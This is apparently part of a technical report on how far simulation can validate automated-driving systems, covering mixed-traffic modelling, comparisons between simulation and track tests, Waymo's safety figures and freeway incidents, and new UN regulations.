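Developers can also test the criterion on sets whose correct result they know. Wu and colleagues drew 1,000 new sets from the same 5,000 crashes as their reference. On injury risk, 87% of them passed on the first score, and at least 99.7% passed on each of the others. Since a set has to pass on everything, at least 13% of sets with nothing wrong would fail. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) calibrates its criterion so that a correct model passes at least 95% of the time.

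The opposite check is whether a useless model would pass. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026), a paper on language models that simulate people, tests its criterion with a simulation that predicts no effect at all. If a braking system lowers the mean impact speed by 0.8 km/h in real crashes and the tolerance is 1 km/h, a simulation in which the system does nothing would count as equivalent, given enough data. That tolerance is too wide for judging the system, regardless of the stated purpose.

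These remedies work only if the developer has not already run the test privately, which a written protocol can't prove. The safest arrangement is for someone else to hold the recordings until the protocol is final, because the developer can't run the test without them.

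## Simulating traffic that mixes automated and human-driven vehicles

Nobody has recordings of traffic in which 40% of the cars are automated, so engineers cannot hold some back to check a simulation against. A what-if scenario about today's traffic is easier to check, because an engineer who simulates a junction with twice as many pedestrians can film a busier junction and compare the two.

To simulate traffic with many automated cars, the modeller has to decide how automated cars drive, how people behave near them, and how automated cars interact with each other. Recordings contain a fair amount of data on how automated cars drive, less on how people react to them, and almost none on how automated cars interact.

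### Modelling the automated cars

The quickest way to simulate an automated car is to change the settings of a human driver model. Modellers often assume that automated cars react faster than people and keep steadier gaps, so they shorten the reaction time, remove random variation and choose a new time gap.

The time gap chosen for automated cars can determine whether they raise or lower the simulated flow. The lane in the calibration example carried about 1,560 cars an hour when every car had a desired time gap of 1.5 seconds. If 40% of the cars are automated with a desired gap of 0.8 seconds, the flow rises to about 1,830. If their desired gap is 2.2 seconds, it falls to about 1,360. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of Waymo's open recordings in which the automated cars left longer time gaps than people did and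 responded more slowly. On that evidence, the usual assumptions that automated cars keep shorter gaps and react faster are both wrong.

A car-following model also has no parameter for hesitation. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), a user described other cars cutting in while the robotaxi hesitated, leaving it unable to move.

The modeller can instead run the real driving software in several simulated vehicles, as Weber and colleagues proposed. *Energy and Flow Effects of Optimal Automated Driving in Mixed Traffic* (2020) did this on a small scale. One real car and five simulated ones used the same speed controller on a simulated circuit of 74 vehicles, and Vissim's human-driver model moved the rest. Simulated cars running complete driving software hesitate without being programmed to, provided that the simulator also supplies the imperfect sensor data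 that help cause hesitation. But a developer has only its own software, so it must approximate every other maker's cars.

Driving software can also look better among copies of itself than it would in other traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues found that planners trained by self-play overfit to the drivers they trained with. On scenes chosen for difficult interactions, their self-play planner scored 59 among drivers trained the same way and with the same rewards, 45 among IDM drivers and 40 among cautious ones. Part of the gap arises because the self-play traffic is easier. The rule-based planner PDM also scored higher in it, with 29 against 24 among IDM drivers.

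A third method is to train a model on recordings of automated cars. Waymo's open dataset suits this because automated cars made all of its recordings. *Charging While Driving Lanes* (2025) describes another source, the Third Generation Simulation data, which researchers collected by filming traffic from helicopters and overpasses in Chicago and Washington. Most of the automated cars in these data only assisted a driver, so the data are weak evidence about driverless robotaxis.

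### Software updates and different makers

A model trained on recorded driving reproduces the software version in the recordings. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* In January 2023, they filmed driverless robotaxis around Phoenix and Chandler, Arizona, from a helicopter with an 8K camera. They compared the footage with Waymo's open dataset, which shows older software because its clips have not changed since 2021.

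At green lights, the Phoenix robotaxis set off about 2 seconds after the human driver in front, a shorter interval than any in the open dataset, though this is based on only seven cases. Zhang and colleagues also used 775 stops from the dataset, in which a car braked to a stop behind another, to calculate how likely each change in gap and speed was from one tenth of a second to the next. Five of the 38 Phoenix stops were very unlikely by this measure. The open dataset contained too few short gaps and too little sharp braking.

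Zhang and colleagues also report a p-value below 0.0001 for the difference in stopping behaviour, but this overstates the certainty because it treats 29,450 comparisons as independent evidence when they all involve the same 38 stops. The cause of the difference is also unclear, since both the software and the city had changed and Waymo's processing smooths the recorded paths. Whatever the cause, a model fitted to the open dataset would be too gentle to represent today's robotaxis.

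A software update affects each modelling method differently. A developer who runs copies of its own software can load the new version and repeat the simulation. A retuned or trained model needs new recordings, which the vehicle's maker may not publish. Synthetic entries already in a database do not change, so each needs a label with the software version or the date of the recordings used to make it.

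Automated vehicles from different makers also behave differently. Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues studied about 2,600 encounters at junctions where every approach has a stop sign, using Waymo's recordings from six cities and Lyft's from Palo Alto. The table shows the average post-encroachment time (PET) when two vehicles' paths crossed.

| Who passed second | Waymo recordings | Lyft recordings |
|---|---|---|
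| A person, after another person | 4.08 s | 4.68 s |
| The automated car, after a person | 5.33 s | 7.35 s |
| A person, after the automated car | 3.83 s | 3.85 s |

Lyft's cars waited about two seconds longer than Waymo's before crossing behind a person. The companies' different cities may explain part of this difference, since human drivers also differed by 0.6 seconds. A simulated average automated car with a post-encroachment time (PET) of 6.3 seconds would not behave like either company's cars.

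### How people drive near automated cars

People seem to accept smaller gaps when they cut in ahead of an automated car. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars in the open dataset with 3,172 ahead of human drivers. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of a Waymo and 9.57 metres ahead of a human driver. The difference remained among cut-ins at similar speeds, with medians of 7.51 and 9.25 metres. But gaps under 5 metres were less common ahead of Waymos (9.1%) than ahead of human drivers (14.4%).

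A smaller gap isn't necessarily more dangerous. In 91% of the cut-ins ahead of a Waymo, the Waymo was not closing on the other car. The danger comes if the driver who cut in then brakes. Alhuraish and colleagues reconstruct one such case, in which the time to collision fell to 1.1 seconds.

Their measurements are also inconsistent. For the Waymos, the median of the smallest distance during the lane change is 12.10 metres, which is larger than the median gap at its start. This is impossible if both numbers measure the same distance, so a modeller should trust the comparison more than the absolute values. Alhuraish and colleagues propose using the gaps they measured to calibrate traffic simulators, but their data have the same age and smoothing problems that Zhang and colleagues describe.

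At junctions, some drivers exploit cautious automated cars. Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues calculated at each moment which vehicle would reach the point where their paths crossed first if both kept their speed. When a human driver was due to arrive second but went first, that driver had probably taken the other car's turn. This happened more often with Lyft's cars than with Waymo's, which drove more like humans.

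People who crossed behind an automated car also had to brake harder than those who crossed behind a human-driven one. Their peak deceleration averaged 0.69 m/s² in Waymo's recordings, compared with 0.53 behind human-driven cars, and 0.88 compared with 0.61 in Lyft's. Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues suggest that people were unsure whether the automated car would go. All four averages are gentle braking, so they don't show that crashes are more likely.

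The evidence on following distance is harder to interpret. Several studies found that people follow automated cars more closely than human-driven ones, while a field experiment found this only among drivers who trusted the technology. Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues also cite researchers who think the shorter gaps may partly come from how the automated cars collect data, or from differences between drivers. Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues report that one analysis of Waymo data found steadier driving behind automated cars, but Alhuraish and colleagues report that it found more erratic driving.

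There is no evidence in crash data that close following has caused more rear-end crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that other drivers ran into the back of driverless Waymos 40% less often per mile than into human-driven cars in the same areas. People could follow automated cars closely and still hit them less often if those cars rarely brake without warning.

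Surveys and online experiments measure what people say they would do. Ma and Zhang (2022), in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, ran a web-based experiment with 36 drivers. Those with an aggressive or moderate style felt more anxious near automated cars and were more likely to respond aggressively. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (2025) reports a questionnaire in which pedestrians were mostly more cautious near automated cars than near human drivers. A simulation that gave every road user the same reaction to automated cars would therefore misrepresent at least one of these groups.

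### What changes as people get used to them

Most of these results each come from one place and period, often when few people had encountered an automated car. Drivers may cut in more often once they learn that the cars always yield, and anxious drivers may relax. Simulations that raise the share of automated cars usually keep human driving behavior the same, which assumes that neither change will happen.

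Human drivers may react to how an automated car looks, how it drives, or both. *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* describes a driving-simulator experiment designed to separate the two effects. Participants followed a car that looked either automated or human-driven and drove either like an automated car or like a person, giving four combinations. If driving style matters most, engineers can study the reaction today by recording people behind unusually steady human drivers. If appearance matters most, the reaction depends on what people believe about automated cars, and it may change after a news story or when manufacturers hide the sensors.

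Manufacturers also respond to how people drive around their cars. If a company finds that drivers keep going first at junctions when it is its cars' turn, it may make the software more assertive. Drivers then learn that the cars no longer always wait, and the recordings behind the old reaction model become out of date. A model of human reactions therefore needs to include both the date of the driver data and the date of the software the drivers were reacting to.

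### When two automated cars meet

If a share p of the cars is automated and cars meet at random, both cars in an encounter are automated with probability p².

| Share automated | Two people | One of each | Two automated cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.01% | 1.98% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 90.25% | 9.5% | 0.25% |
| 40% | 36% | 48% | 16% |

Raising the share of automated cars from 1% to 40% makes encounters between them 1,600 times as common. At low shares, real robotaxis probably meet more often than random mixing would produce, because they gather at depots and busy pick-up points. Still, Zhang and colleagues saw no lane change by an automated car in Phoenix in which the car ahead or behind in the new lane was also automated, and they describe such interactions as rare. Crashes between automated cars should therefore be very rare in today's data, whether or not these encounters are dangerous.

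Automated cars running identical software can block each other. Suppose two of them reach a junction together, and each follows the rule "if the other car hasn't moved for two seconds, go". Both start, see the other moving and stop, and the cycle repeats. A small random delay would break the tie, but a developer who simulates only one automated car among human drivers would never find the fault. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who spent 50 minutes behind two Waymos at a junction. The cause is unknown, and one stuck car may simply have blocked the other.

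Different fleets can also affect one another. If one company trains its software on recordings in which another company's cars always yield, the software may learn to expect this, and could then misjudge those cars if their next update changes how they behave. Distelzweig and colleagues' result suggests that this risk is real, because their planner also did worse among drivers it had not trained with.

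### Trials on real roads

Researchers can create some mixed traffic experimentally. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) reports an experiment in which 21 or 22 cars drove round a single-lane ring 260 metres long. The human drivers were told to drive safely and close any widening gap, and stop-and-go waves formed without any obstacle. When software took control of one car's speed, the wave died out. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the wave returned after that car went back to human control, which is good evidence that the controlled car had caused the change. However, with only one lane, nobody could cut in ahead of the controlled car.

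A later trial put 100 controlled cars into ordinary traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that one of these cars, driving in one of the four lanes, reduced both the swings in speed and the speed differences between vehicles. Roadside cameras tracked all the vehicles on the stretch, so the researchers could measure the effect on drivers outside the experiment.

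Even 100 cars are a small share of this traffic. Hickert and colleagues use recordings of the same motorway that contain about 600,000 vehicles over ten days, or 60,000 a day. If each controlled car passed five times a day, the 100 cars would make up less than 1% of the vehicles. The trial shows that a few cars can smooth traffic on a real road, but it wasn't designed to measure how often people cut in ahead of such cars when they make up 40% of traffic.

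### Partial checks

Many simulations that vary the share of automated vehicles have not been compared with real mixed traffic. *Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles Interacting in a Roundabout* (2023) simulated traffic with 20% to 100% automated cars and found that emissions, fuel use and crossing times were lowest when every car was automated. Ten people also compared the simulated traffic at 20% and 80%, and five found it smoother at 80%. Their opinions can't validate the simulation, because none of them is likely to have seen a real roundabout with 80% automated cars.

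An engineer can check the simulated human drivers, automated cars and encounters between them against separate recordings, then compare the complete simulation with a city that has a few robotaxis. The citywide comparison can miss errors that would matter if automated cars were more common. Suppose the model gives every kind of encounter the same rate of near misses, but near misses are really twice as common in encounters between a human driver and an automated car. If automated cars made up 1% of traffic, total near misses would be only 2% higher than predicted, which an engineer would hardly notice. At 40%, the total would be 48% higher. The engineer should therefore count near misses for each kind of encounter as well as in total. Even then, 100,000 recorded encounters at a 1% share would include only about ten between two automated cars.

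**Forecasting a city before its fleet grows.** This is the best available test of whether people change their behaviour, provided that the researchers fix the forecast in advance:

1. They record junctions in the city where the fleet will grow and in a similar city without robotaxis.
2. They publish the model and its forecast for a stated fleet size and software version.
3. They record the same junctions again after the fleet has grown.
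4. They subtract the change in the comparison city from the change in the robotaxi city.

Suppose the researchers forecast that the median cut-in gap will shrink by 1.0 metre. It shrinks by 1.5 metres in the robotaxi city and by 0.4 metres in the other, so the fleet accounts for about 1.1 metres and the forecast was close. If the company has updated its software in the meantime, the researchers also need to run the model with the new version to tell whether the people or the cars changed.

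Zhang and colleagues' comparison resembles an unplanned forecast test, because a model fitted to the older recordings would have predicted the Phoenix robotaxis' behaviour badly. The Interstate 24 trial came closer to a planned test. Hickert and colleagues report that researchers used a calibrated simulation of the road to prepare for it. That simulation lacked the motorway's stop-and-go waves, so it couldn't predict how well automated cars would smooth them.

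Passing the forecast test at a small share of automated cars also doesn't guarantee passing it at a large one. Three cars in a row are all automated in 0.0125% of cases at a 5% share and in 6.4% at 40%. If such groups behave differently, for example because none of their cars will let a merging driver in, the forecast test at 5% would miss it.

**Varying the assumptions.** The engineer can repeat the simulation with different values for the uncertain assumptions and see which conclusions still hold. The table extends the lane example at a 40% share, with the cars in random order, and also varies how closely people follow automated cars.

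| Time gap the automated cars want | People follow automated cars as they follow anyone (1.5 s) | People follow automated cars more closely (1.1 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 1,830 cars an hour | 1,940 |
| 1.5 s | 1,560 | 1,640 |
| 2.2 s | 1,360 | 1,420 |

The lane carries 1,560 cars per hour today. It would carry more if automated cars kept a 0.8-second gap and fewer if they kept a 2.2-second gap, however human drivers react. The human reaction determines whether the lane carries more or fewer cars only if automated cars keep about the same gap as people do. An engineer with a limited budget should therefore measure the automated cars' gaps first.

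Distelzweig and colleagues' hybrid planner uses PDM's rules and switches to the self-play policy when every path that PDM proposes would fail. It scored higher than PDM alone in all eight kinds of traffic, on both the random and the difficult scenes. This is stronger evidence for the hybrid planner than a win in one kind of traffic would be, although all eight ran in the same simulator and may share its errors.

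Varying the assumptions tests only those the engineer has thought of. None of the six cases in the lane example includes a robotaxi that stops and waits for help, which would bring the flow on a single lane to zero.

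## How far simulation can replace road testing

Developers who argue for simulation may be making any of three claims. One is that simulation can replace road miles, so a company can launch on simulated evidence alone. Another is that simulation can reduce the road miles needed, because simulated results plus some real driving support the same conclusion as much more real driving. The most modest is that simulation can show which real tests are worth running.

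Simulation could replace road miles, reduce them, or help choose tests, and each use needs different evidence. If simulation replaces road miles, a vehicle that passes a scenario in simulation must almost always pass it on the road, because no later test would catch the exceptions. To reduce road miles, developers need to know how simulated results relate to real ones. To choose tests, they only need the cases that fail in simulation to fail more often in reality than other cases do.

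### The same tests in simulation and on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a right turn in which a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian started, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating and how long the hesitation lasted. They counted a case as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, which happened in about 2% of 1,294 simulated cases.

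They then took seven cases to a test track in California: two that had been unsafe in simulation, three that were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two that were clearly safe. A real car ran the same driving software, Apollo, and a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half a day for about 25 runs.

The two cases that were unsafe in simulation produced unsafe behaviour in 5 of 8 track runs, including one collision. The five cases that were safe in simulation stayed safe in 14 of 15 track runs. The exception was a near miss at 1.94 metres, where the simulated distance had been 5.85 metres.

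These results support using simulation to choose tests, since the cases it flagged were unsafe about nine times as often as the others. They give much weaker support for replacing road tests. If the same shares held for all 1,294 cases, about 16 of the 26 flagged cases would be unsafe in reality, but so would about 85 of the 1,268 that passed. The estimate of 85 is probably too high, because most of the 15 runs came from borderline cases. But even if only 2% of the passed cases were unsafe in reality, that would be 25 cases, more than the 16 the simulator correctly flagged.

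A German research project, VVM, compared simulation with a proving ground for a Level 4 system, which drives without human help under stated conditions. In *Empirical Simulation Validation* (2023), Hungar, Temme and colleagues ran the same software through seven scenarios in both settings, including a lane blocked by a parked vehicle and a left turn across traffic that had priority. In their left-turn example, the vehicle turned ahead of the approaching car in both settings, along nearly the same path. The simulated speed stayed within 1 m/s of the real speed, a limit the researchers call illustrative.

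For some uses that limit would be too wide. A car turning at 5 m/s covers 20 metres in 4 seconds, and at 6 m/s it takes 3.3. That 0.7-second difference is large when the gap to the other car is about a second. The simulator also used log replay for the other car, so the comparison did not test road-user models. Its sensor model produced too few lidar "ghosts" (detections of objects that do not exist). Hungar and colleagues do not report what share of failures or passes carried over.

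Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) later measured those shares on a small scale in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They drove a model car around obstacles on indoor tracks and repeated the tests in a simulated copy. They tested two driving systems, a neural network that steers directly from camera images and a system that detects obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a path.

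The simulator predicted some failures that did not happen in real runs and missed others that did. On a harder layout, the camera system left the lane in all five simulated runs but in none of the five real ones. The depth-sensor system passed all eight simulated runs on the same layout but failed four of the eight real ones. In an unfamiliar room, the camera system passed all three simulated runs but failed all three real ones.

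Two further tests suggested that the sensors were the cause. When the researchers gave the depth-sensor system the exact obstacle positions, it passed all eight runs in both settings. When they inserted simulated objects into the real car's live sensor data (mixed reality), the number of failures matched the real car's in all six combinations of layout and system. Tests of a model car at walking pace are weak evidence about a full-size car at 50 km/h, but the errors came from sensing, which is also the hard part to simulate at full size. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, likewise thought that a simulator good enough for testing planning might be unsuitable for testing perception.

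The following comparison counts runs the same way for both studies. For the model car, it compares the simulated result for each combination of layout and system with the real runs of that combination.

| Study | Real runs | Simulated failures that also occurred in reality | Simulated passes that held in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues, full-size car | 23 | 5 of 8 | 14 of 15 |
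| Lambertenghi and colleagues, model car | 29 | 0 of 5 | 17 of 24 |

Both samples are small. Even if the first study's eight runs were independent, the true share of reproduced failures could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

Larger comparisons are scarce. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies that measure or reduce the difference between simulation and reality. Only 61 used more than one of four kinds of measure (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes). The reviewers could not establish how many studies traced an error in the simulator to a changed test result. They called for public sets of paired tests that report all four kinds of measure, so that readers can tell false confidence (a pass in simulation and a failure in reality) from false alarms.

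### Simulators that disagree

Researchers can make many more comparisons between two simulators than between a simulator and a test track. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a simple simulator, which gives the driving software the exact position of every object, and a detailed one with more realistic physics. The pass-or-fail results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. Nearly all the matches were passes, and only 1.7% of scenarios ended in failure in both simulators.

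Sorokin and colleagues write that the simple simulator mostly erred by missing failures, but the precision and recall they report imply that it more often raised false alarms. Their search results show that it can still miss many failures. In a cut-in scenario, six searches, each with about 600 runs in the simple simulator, found no failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. Searches in the detailed simulator found about 129 failures each, with half as many runs.

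Sorokin and colleagues then trained a model to predict where the two simulators would agree. They ran a scenario in the simple simulator when the model predicted agreement and in the detailed one otherwise. This method found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone in the same time, and used 31% fewer detailed simulations. A developer could use the same method to choose which scenarios to test on a track, but the prediction model needs hundreds of paired results to learn from, and paired track results cost far more than paired simulations.

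Simulation results can also vary between identical runs. Fremont and colleagues simulated each of four track runs five times with the same settings. On average, the simulated paths differed from one another about a quarter as much as they differed from the real path. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and parallel processes as other causes, which lie within simulators.

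A test is flaky if it can pass on one run and fail on another when nothing has changed. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure, and discarded them. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study that found potential flakiness in a third of the scenarios it ran in CARLA, a widely used simulator.

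Discarding flaky tests is risky because scenarios close to the edge of failure are the most likely to pass on some runs and fail on others. If a vehicle crashes in 30% of the runs of one scenario, a single run will miss the problem 70% of the time, while ten runs will include at least one crash 97% of the time. Real tests vary too. In one of Fremont and colleagues' cases, the closest distance on the track ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. A fair comparison is therefore between the failure rate in repeated simulations and the failure rate in repeated real runs.

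### Situations nobody modelled

A simulator cannot produce an object or a behaviour that its models cannot represent. If simulated workers never wave traffic into the oncoming lane, no number of simulated miles will show how an ADS responds to that signal.

Developers reply that simulation can still combine familiar elements in ways nobody planned. Waymo argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that closed-loop simulation lets it discover and test some of the rarest events before its cars meet them. Its example is a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three freeway lanes, which is dangerous to stage and rare on the road. The reply works for this event because every element of it is ordinary, but not for the worker, whom someone first has to see on a road and then add to the simulator. Waymo (2020) described its process similarly, as a continuous loop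 of track tests, simulation and public driving.

### Exchange rates and coverage

Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award, was asked in an interview about an American company's claim of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident, and he dismissed it as technically meaningless (肖, 2026, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*). In Sifakis's view, a company that reports simulated miles needs to state how they relate to real miles and what weather, roads and vehicle configuration the tests used.

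Sifakis's deeper complaint is that engineers have criteria for deciding whether tests of conventional software have covered the relevant possibilities, but none for automated vehicles. Sifakis therefore sees no scientific basis for declaring a robotaxi safe. Sifakis counts about 15 basic manoeuvres and says that engineers can check each one separately, but that they must also check the combinations, which is harder. Fifteen manoeuvres allow 225 sequences of two and 3,375 sequences of three, even without varying the traffic. Sifakis advises Caocao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans its own robotaxi fleet, and so has an interest in how the industry proves safety, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

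Half of the objection has a partial answer. An exchange rate can exist for one measurement in one kind of scenario, provided that someone measures it. *Sim2Val* (2025) paired 138 real events at intersections with simulated versions of the same events and added 781 events that were only simulated. The question was how close the car came, on average, to other objects. The method corrects the average of the real events:

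estimate = real average − b × (simulated average of the paired events − simulated average of all events)

Suppose the real average for 138 events is 3.0 metres, and the simulator gives 3.4 metres for the same events and 3.1 metres for all 919. The paired events were evidently easier than usual by 0.3 metres, so with b = 1 the estimate drops to 2.7 metres. The simulator's error of 0.4 metres cancels out because it affects both simulated averages.

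With this correction, the 138 real events gave as precise an estimate as 807 real events would have given without simulation, so each simulated event was worth about 0.86 of a real one. That rate depends on the correlation of 0.995 between simulated and real results, which was probably so high because the simulator reconstructed recorded drives. With a correlation of 0.5, the same simulations would make the 138 real events worth only about 175. The method also requires the outcome of interest to occur in the real data. If none of the 138 events ended in a crash, the paired real and simulated results cannot correct a simulated crash rate.

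This is good evidence that simulation can reduce road testing for common measurements. For total mileage, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that a "mileage multiplier", which extends real mileage with virtual miles, has every validation problem of the simulator, since small errors in a model can lead to large errors in the result.

Coverage is harder to assess. Engineers can count how much of the operational design domain their tests include, but only for conditions they thought to list. They can use data from real driving to estimate what the list leaves out. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of encounters. If 50 types appear once among 100,000 encounters, that chance is about 1 in 2,000. The estimate depends on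 how finely engineers divide encounters into types, and a new type need not be dangerous.

### Training and testing in one simulator

Many developers use simulation to train driving software as well as to test it. Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that works only because of an error in the simulator.

Suppose simulated drivers react in 0.5 seconds and brake at 4 m/s², while real drivers take 1.5 seconds to react. A vehicle under test merges in front of a car travelling 5 m/s faster. In the simulator, a gap of 5.6 metres is enough, so the software learns that 7 metres is safe. Every test run in the same simulator confirms this. On the road, the car behind would close the 7-metre gap before its driver began to brake.

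Waymo uses simulation for both purposes and describes a related risk that its automated driver could end up "grading its own homework". To address this, it uses a separate AI system, the Critic, to look for undesirable driving in simulation and on the road. This helps when the driving itself looks bad. In the merging example, the merge looks smooth because the other, simulated driver reacts faster than people do, and a critic would have to notice that.

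A second simulator with different road-user models is a better check on such errors. According to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), a test result should be more reliable when two simulators agree on it. The reviewers of the 235 studies caution that simulators can agree with each other without matching reality, and two simulators may share a fault if their makers relied on the same data. Developers should keep at least one simulator out of training, because the planner in the mixed-traffic experiments did worse among unfamiliar simulated drivers.

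### A low failure rate in mild traffic

An ADS may rarely crash in simulation because the simulated road users are more courteous than real ones. A developer can check for this by running a model of a human driver through the same traffic and comparing its crash rate with that of real drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles in an IIHS study covering about 50 million miles. If the modelled driver had only 0.4 crashes per million miles on comparable simulated roads, either the simulated traffic would be too easy or the model would drive better than people do.

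An ADS with 0.1 crashes per million simulated miles may have a quarter of the modelled human's crash rate in the same traffic. That comparison holds only if the dangers missing from the simulator would have been equally hard for both. If the simulator leaves out pedestrians in dark clothing, whom this ADS detects badly, the ratio overstates the ADS's advantage.

### What happened on the road

Far more road data is available now than during earlier debates about simulation. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes Waymo's September figure of 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) gives the distance as 271 million driverless miles. The data run to the end of June 2026. An 82% reduction would mean about 185 injury crashes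 instead of the 1,026 expected with human drivers, or 0.7 per million miles instead of 3.8.

The IIHS study found a smaller reduction of 68%, with 1.28 crashes per million miles. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the IIHS study covers a shorter distance and may not count the same crashes, but its figure does not come from the company's own analysis.

These results show that Waymo's whole process, which includes track tests, simulation and supervised driving, has produced cars that injure fewer people than human drivers do. They cannot show how much simulation contributed, because Waymo has no comparison fleet developed without it. The evidence on deaths is more limited, because Waymo's cars have driven only about as far as a test fleet with no deaths would need to drive to demonstrate its safety, and Waymo has changed its software along the way.

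An average over all miles can also hide a recurring fault in one kind of place. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that federal records list 13 cases in which Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway construction areas, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. In Phoenix, the cars drove past signs marking the ramps as closed. AutoConnectedCar's *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* (2026) reports that another cause given in the recall filing was that the software prioritised avoiding other hazards over recognising the construction zone.

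Waymo took its cars off freeways on 19 May 2026, issued a recall in June and later resumed freeway driving, starting with Phoenix. In November, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted the company's freeway driving from 11 November, calling it an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them.

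Waymo has described its preparation only in general terms. A post on how its software learns included a rendered drive through a construction zone (Waymo, 2023). The company later said that its work on freeways combined structured testing, simulation and public driving (Waymo, 2024). Neither source establishes whether the simulations included closed freeway lanes or ramps, or how the software performed if they did. The incidents are therefore not evidence for or against simulation in particular.

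### What a few real miles can test

A small test fleet cannot measure a death rate, but it can test a simulator's predictions about common events. Suppose a simulator predicts that an ADS will brake hard 20 times per 1,000 miles on a set of city routes. The developer publishes the forecast, freezes the software version and drives 10,000 miles. If the forecast is right, the count should fall between about 172 and 228. If the real rate is 25% higher than predicted, the count will exceed that range about nine times in ten. Ten cars averaging 25 miles per hour for eight hours a day would cover the distance in five days.

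Even if a simulator correctly predicts how often an automated vehicle brakes hard on ordinary streets, its estimated crash rate may be wrong, because a crash also depends on what the driver behind does next. If the braking prediction is wrong, there is little reason to trust the estimated crash rate.

Track tests can check scenarios that the vehicle passed in simulation, where a wrong result would create false confidence. The developer should draw these scenarios at random, because hand-picked ones do not represent the rest. If the vehicle passes 60 of them on the track without a failure, probably fewer than 5% of all the simulated passes would fail there. With 300 and no failures, the limit falls to 1%. At the pace of Fremont and colleagues, 300 runs would take about six full days, plus set-up for each different scenario.

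Random testing alone would waste runs on easy cases, so a developer also needs tests near the boundary between passing and failing, where a simulator error is most likely to change the result. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues propose comparing this targeted selection with random selection on a fixed test budget. The targeted results, like those of any search for failures, do not give an overall failure rate.

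Rare situations need their own road test. Suppose a simulator predicts that an ADS will miss one freeway closure in 100, and the developer then sends the car past 50 real closures with a safety driver on board. If the prediction is right, the car will miss three or more closures only about 1.4% of the time, so three misses would be strong evidence against the simulator. No misses would be weak evidence in its favour, because a system that misses 3% of closures would also miss none of the 50 about one time in five.

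After a software update, a developer can rerun the simulations overnight and repeat only the real tests whose predictions have changed. But *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* concludes that after a change to the sensor setup, the complete system needs its full field test again.

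## Rules for using simulation results as safety evidence

After comparing its simulator with track tests, a developer still has to persuade whoever decides whether the car may go on sale. In the European Union and Japan, an approval authority checks each new type of vehicle before sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the federal standards.

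On 24 June 2026 WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, adopted two regulations on automated driving systems (ADSs). Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's approvals. Their technical requirements are the same. Both start at Level 3, where the car drives itself under some conditions but a person must take over on request.

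### Legal status in December 2026

| Instrument | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GTR 26 | Established 24 June 2026 | A template that each country may put into its own law |
| R185 | Draft until the end of January 2027 | Binding in the countries that apply it |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, last consolidated 24 March 2026 | Binding throughout the EU |
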